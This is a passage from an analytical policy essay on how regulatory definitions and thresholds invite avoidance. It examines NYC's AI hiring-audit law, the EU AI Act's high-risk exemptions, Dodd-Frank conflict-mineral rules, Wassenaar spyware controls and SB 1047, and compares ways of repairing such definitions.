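Real firms respond to thresholds in this way. French labour law adds many duties when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size and a sharp drop at 50. Some of those firms may have evaded the duties by under-reporting their staff, but either way the threshold changed the official figures.

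### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Open-ended wording can also go wrong, although it should leave less room for avoidance because it has no fixed threshold to stay under. One example is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor each year to check it for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants.

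The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in employment decisions. An earlier proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then defined the phrase to include a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

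Oddly, the definition of weight can exclude a tool when its influence increases. An employer that gives an algorithm's score 34 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a test 33 per cent each, is using a covered tool. If the employer drops the test and gives the score and the interview 50 per cent each, the tool is no longer covered, provided the employer never uses the score to overrule anyone.

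Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 a notice to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might email the notice to applicants instead of posting it. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 267 employers with New York jobs, 14 had posted audits. Compliance was 100 per cent if only those 14 used covered tools, 28 per cent if 50 did, and 7 per cent if 200 did.

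Employer surveys suggest that AI hiring tools are common, so perfect compliance is hard to believe. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether. This is avoidance, and it helps applicants only if the people who replaced the tools were less biased.

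The published audits probably give too favourable a picture. Auditors calculate an *impact ratio* by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If an employer selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

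An employer with a bad result has good reason to keep it private. The New York law does not forbid biased tools, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue under federal discrimination law. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one violation. For an employer with a 2 per cent chance of paying that, the expected cost is about $11,000, far less than a discrimination case could cost.

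The number of published audits grew. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. But we still can't tell from this count how many employers should have published an audit.

### What the Comptroller found

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) claims that employers have "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them. This is closer to the truth in practice than in law. The department can disagree with an employer and seek a penalty, but enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score.

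In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings for July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75 per cent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

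The department (DCWP) said in testimony about a later bill that it had not received a significant number of complaints. Given the hotline results, that is very weak evidence that employers were complying. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

By the perfect-enforcement test, the law has both kinds of fault. An inspector with access to hiring records could catch employers that misdescribe how they use a tool, but could do nothing about one that really does give the score exactly half the weight. The law also does little to support the case for open-ended scope in general, because words like "substantially" reduce avoidance only if someone other than the company can learn the facts and challenge its answer.

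### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also lets companies assess themselves, but with more checks. Its Annex III lists uses of AI that are normally *high-risk*, including hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision.

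The provider must show that the system does one of four limited jobs: a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or preparing for an assessment. A program that converts CVs into a standard format could qualify, but one that ranks applicants by predicted performance could not, because a system that profiles people always remains high-risk.

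Like a New York employer, the provider classifies its own system first. But it must record its reasons before selling the system and give them to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database, so officials at least know which systems to examine. The authorities can reclassify the system, and the provider can be fined if it misclassified it to escape the rules.

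The European Commission proposed removing that registration duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Removing it would have made it much harder for officials to learn which providers had exempted themselves. The deal of 7 May 2026 apparently kept the duty, since Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the deal would require providers to register AI systems in the database.

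The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original high-risk deadline, as ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus* (2026) notes. They postponed the duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how many providers claim the exemption or how often officials reject it. The Commission's classification guidelines were still in draft when the final text appeared, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

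The same amendments narrowed another route into the high-risk category, which covers AI used as a *safety component* of a product. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function when its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not count. This spares many harmless products, but it gives the provider's description more influence over what is covered.

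Open-ended wording looks more promising in the Act's new ban on AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows, a provider may not market a system, even one with another purpose, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban sets no numerical threshold that a provider could stay under. Outsiders can also discover the harm, since victims may find the images and researchers can test the system, whereas a rejected job applicant sees very little of the employer's process.

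### Conflict minerals and the cost of breadth in Congo

Drafters who worry about gaps often want to define scope broadly and rely on compliance checks to separate the harmful cases from the rest. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, took roughly this approach. Many armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo financed themselves from mines. The law requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to investigate and report whether tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from Congo or its nine neighbours. It sets no minimum quantity and does not ban the minerals.

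The cheapest way for a company to comply was to buy elsewhere. If tracing a year's supply of Congolese tantalum costs $100,000 and buying Australian tantalum instead adds only $20,000, a phone maker will switch, even if its Congolese supplier has never dealt with an armed group. The US Securities and Exchange Commission expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on initial compliance, an estimate that left out the cost to Congolese miners.

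*Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) used a national household survey to compare infant deaths before and after the law in villages near the affected mines and in other villages. It estimated that the law raised the probability of infant death near those mines by at least 143 per cent. It also found suggestive evidence that mothers used less health care as mining income fell. The survey included a limited number of births near these mines, so the size of the increase is less certain than the fact that deaths rose.

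Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, compared violence across Congolese territories and found that, after the law, looting of civilians increased and battles between militias shifted towards gold-mining areas. The law covers gold too, but a smuggler can carry a valuable amount in a pocket, so buyers' caution affected gold much less. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More Legislation, More Violence?*, studied a longer period and estimated that, in a territory with an average number of gold mines, battles increased by 44 per cent, looting by 51 per cent and riots by 28 per cent.

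The studies measure the combined effect of the law, the companies' reaction and, to some extent, the government's mining ban. Congo's president suspended small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and electronics companies then began refusing minerals from smelters that could not show a clean source. Companies did not file their first reports until 2014. A rebellion in 2012 and 2013 makes these causes harder to separate, although comparing areas with different minerals helps.

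Supporters of the law use a different measure, the presence of armed groups at mines. In 2010, UN experts described nearly every deposit in the Kivu provinces as under military control. In 2016, surveys by the research group IPIS found that about four in five miners of tin, tantalum and tungsten worked at sites with no reported armed groups. Both sides could be right if armed groups left those mines and fought over gold instead. In 2024, GAO found no evidence that the reporting rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, but found that it was associated with a spread of violence, particularly around small gold mines.

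This is good evidence that broad scope can hurt the people a law is meant to protect, but it does not show that every broad definition does so. The damage was severe because buyers could easily leave, miners had few other ways to earn a living, and it was hard to prove that a mineral was clean. The EU's later law avoids singling out one region by applying to conflict-affected and high-risk areas worldwide, and it exempts importers of small volumes.

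### Intrusion software and the veto of SB 1047

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, tried to restrict the sale of spyware to repressive governments. They defined *intrusion software* as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

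Security researchers need much of the same technology. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher may write code that exploits it and explain the method to a manufacturer abroad. Read literally, the definition could require an export licence for that explanation. It was broad enough to threaten defensive research because the drafters had described features that such research shares with attack tools.

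When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the proposal. Much of the evidence consisted of predictions from companies that would have had to comply. HP did stop sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year, citing the legal complications. But EU countries had applied the 2013 text since the end of 2014 without a well-documented collapse in security research. In 2016, Italy used its export controls to revoke the general licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company.

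The members narrowed the text in December 2017. They replaced the control on software for the "operation" of intrusion software with one on "command and control", and exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States adopted the revised controls only in October 2021. It had gone almost eight years without these particular controls because the original definition was broad enough to alarm defenders.

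Governor Newsom relied more on argument than evidence when he vetoed California's SB 1047. He objected that the bill ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. In effect, he was arguing that the same threshold was both too narrow and too broad. He also wanted regulation to depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

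These are reasonable objections to using compute as a proxy, but Newsom did not show how many harmless uses the bill would have burdened or at what cost. He did sign SB 53, which kept the same threshold but reduced the burden (B in the threshold model). This suggests that the burden mattered at least as much to his veto as the definition did.

### Repairs and what they cost in certainty

Most repairs to a fixed definition add some judgment. They differ mainly in who makes that judgment and how many people have to consider whether it could affect them.

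| Repair | Gap it addresses | Cost in certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all for known harmful uses | Items just outside a list | Every seller must judge what it knows about its buyers |
| Aggregation rule | Goods, chips or training split into small parts | Companies need information about related transactions |
| Presumption plus official designation | Harmful cases below a threshold | Companies near the threshold cannot be sure they are outside |
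| Capability test | Models that are more dangerous than their compute suggests | Developers cannot know the result before training |
| Delegated power to amend | Thresholds that go out of date | Companies cannot be sure a threshold will last |

Catch-alls cover the widest range of transactions, but because they depend on what the seller knows, they can give sellers an incentive not to ask what a buyer does, so that they can later claim they did not know. The presumption of knowledge in the US chip rule of November 2026 reduces this incentive, but it also raises costs for honest exporters, who have to find out more about each data centre.

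Aggregation is the easiest fix when one company controls all the parts. A developer can count its fine-tuning together with the original training run, but an exporter would have much more trouble learning whether two data centres owned by different companies are working on the same model. Aggregation also doesn't cover a single efficient model that falls below the threshold.

Developers gain less by staying just below a threshold if officials can also designate models that fall under it. In the earlier example, coverage costs $30 million. If officials have a 50 per cent chance of designating a model at the threshold, stopping there saves only $15 million on average. Developers would then stop there only if their models would otherwise be up to 11 per cent above the threshold, rather than up to 23 per cent. The EU has this power for general-purpose AI models. Combining a threshold with designation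 is a better compromise than a purely open-ended definition, because small developers can still rely on the threshold in practice. But the 50 per cent is an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero if officials rarely learn about models below the threshold.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using capabilities as a key trigger for extra safety measures, because they are a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself. Aviation regulators can limit risk directly. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are still far too unreliable for that, and a company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. Capability tests have a similar problem if the developer chooses the test, though independent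 testing would help.

A delegated power to amend lets officials correct a threshold without a new law, but this helps only if they notice the problem and want to fix it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold this way, subject to objection by the Parliament or the Council. California's officials can only advise the legislature, an arrangement that gives companies more stability but leaves an outdated threshold in force until a majority of legislators votes to change it.

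### How quickly definitions change

The table compares the time between an old definition and its replacement.

| Definition | Who had to agree | Old text | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict diamonds | Every Kimberley participant | 2002 | None |
| Intrusion software | Every Wassenaar member | December 2013 | December 2017 |
| Siamese rosewood | Two-thirds of CITES members voting | March 2013 | October 2016 |
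| Safety component in the EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| AI chips in US export rules | The US executive branch | October 2022 | October 2023 |
| Frontier model in New York's RAISE Act | Legislature and governor | December 2025 | Early 2026 |

Consensus bodies are the slowest to change their definitions because a single member can block a change. The Wassenaar members still agreed to narrow their spyware control within four years, perhaps because the new text was acceptable both to governments that wanted to keep the control and to companies that wanted to protect security research. In the diamond scheme, by contrast, any definition that includes state forces threatens some of the governments that must agree to it.

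Legislatures can change a definition about as quickly as agencies can. New York City's definition of a covered hiring tool took about seven months to go from a first proposal in September 2022, through a revision and two public hearings, to a final rule the following April, according to CIO Dive. The EU amendments took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to adoption, even though two lawmaking bodies had to agree. New York State's legislature was faster still, because it was carrying out changes agreed with the governor when she signed the original law.

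Legislatures are slow mainly when nobody forces them to decide. The US House passed its bill on remote access to chips in January 2026, and the Senate had not acted when the Commerce Department issued its own rule in November. An agency can act even faster by writing to one company, as the US government did when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20.

Quick changes to a rule do not always fix its gaps. New York's rewrite removed the distillation rule, and the EU's narrowed the safety-component definition, although it also added the ban on sexual images. American agencies have also reversed their own rules quickly. Exporters who traced their customers' owners to comply with the short-lived affiliates rule now have to decide whether to keep those records up to date in case the rule returns.
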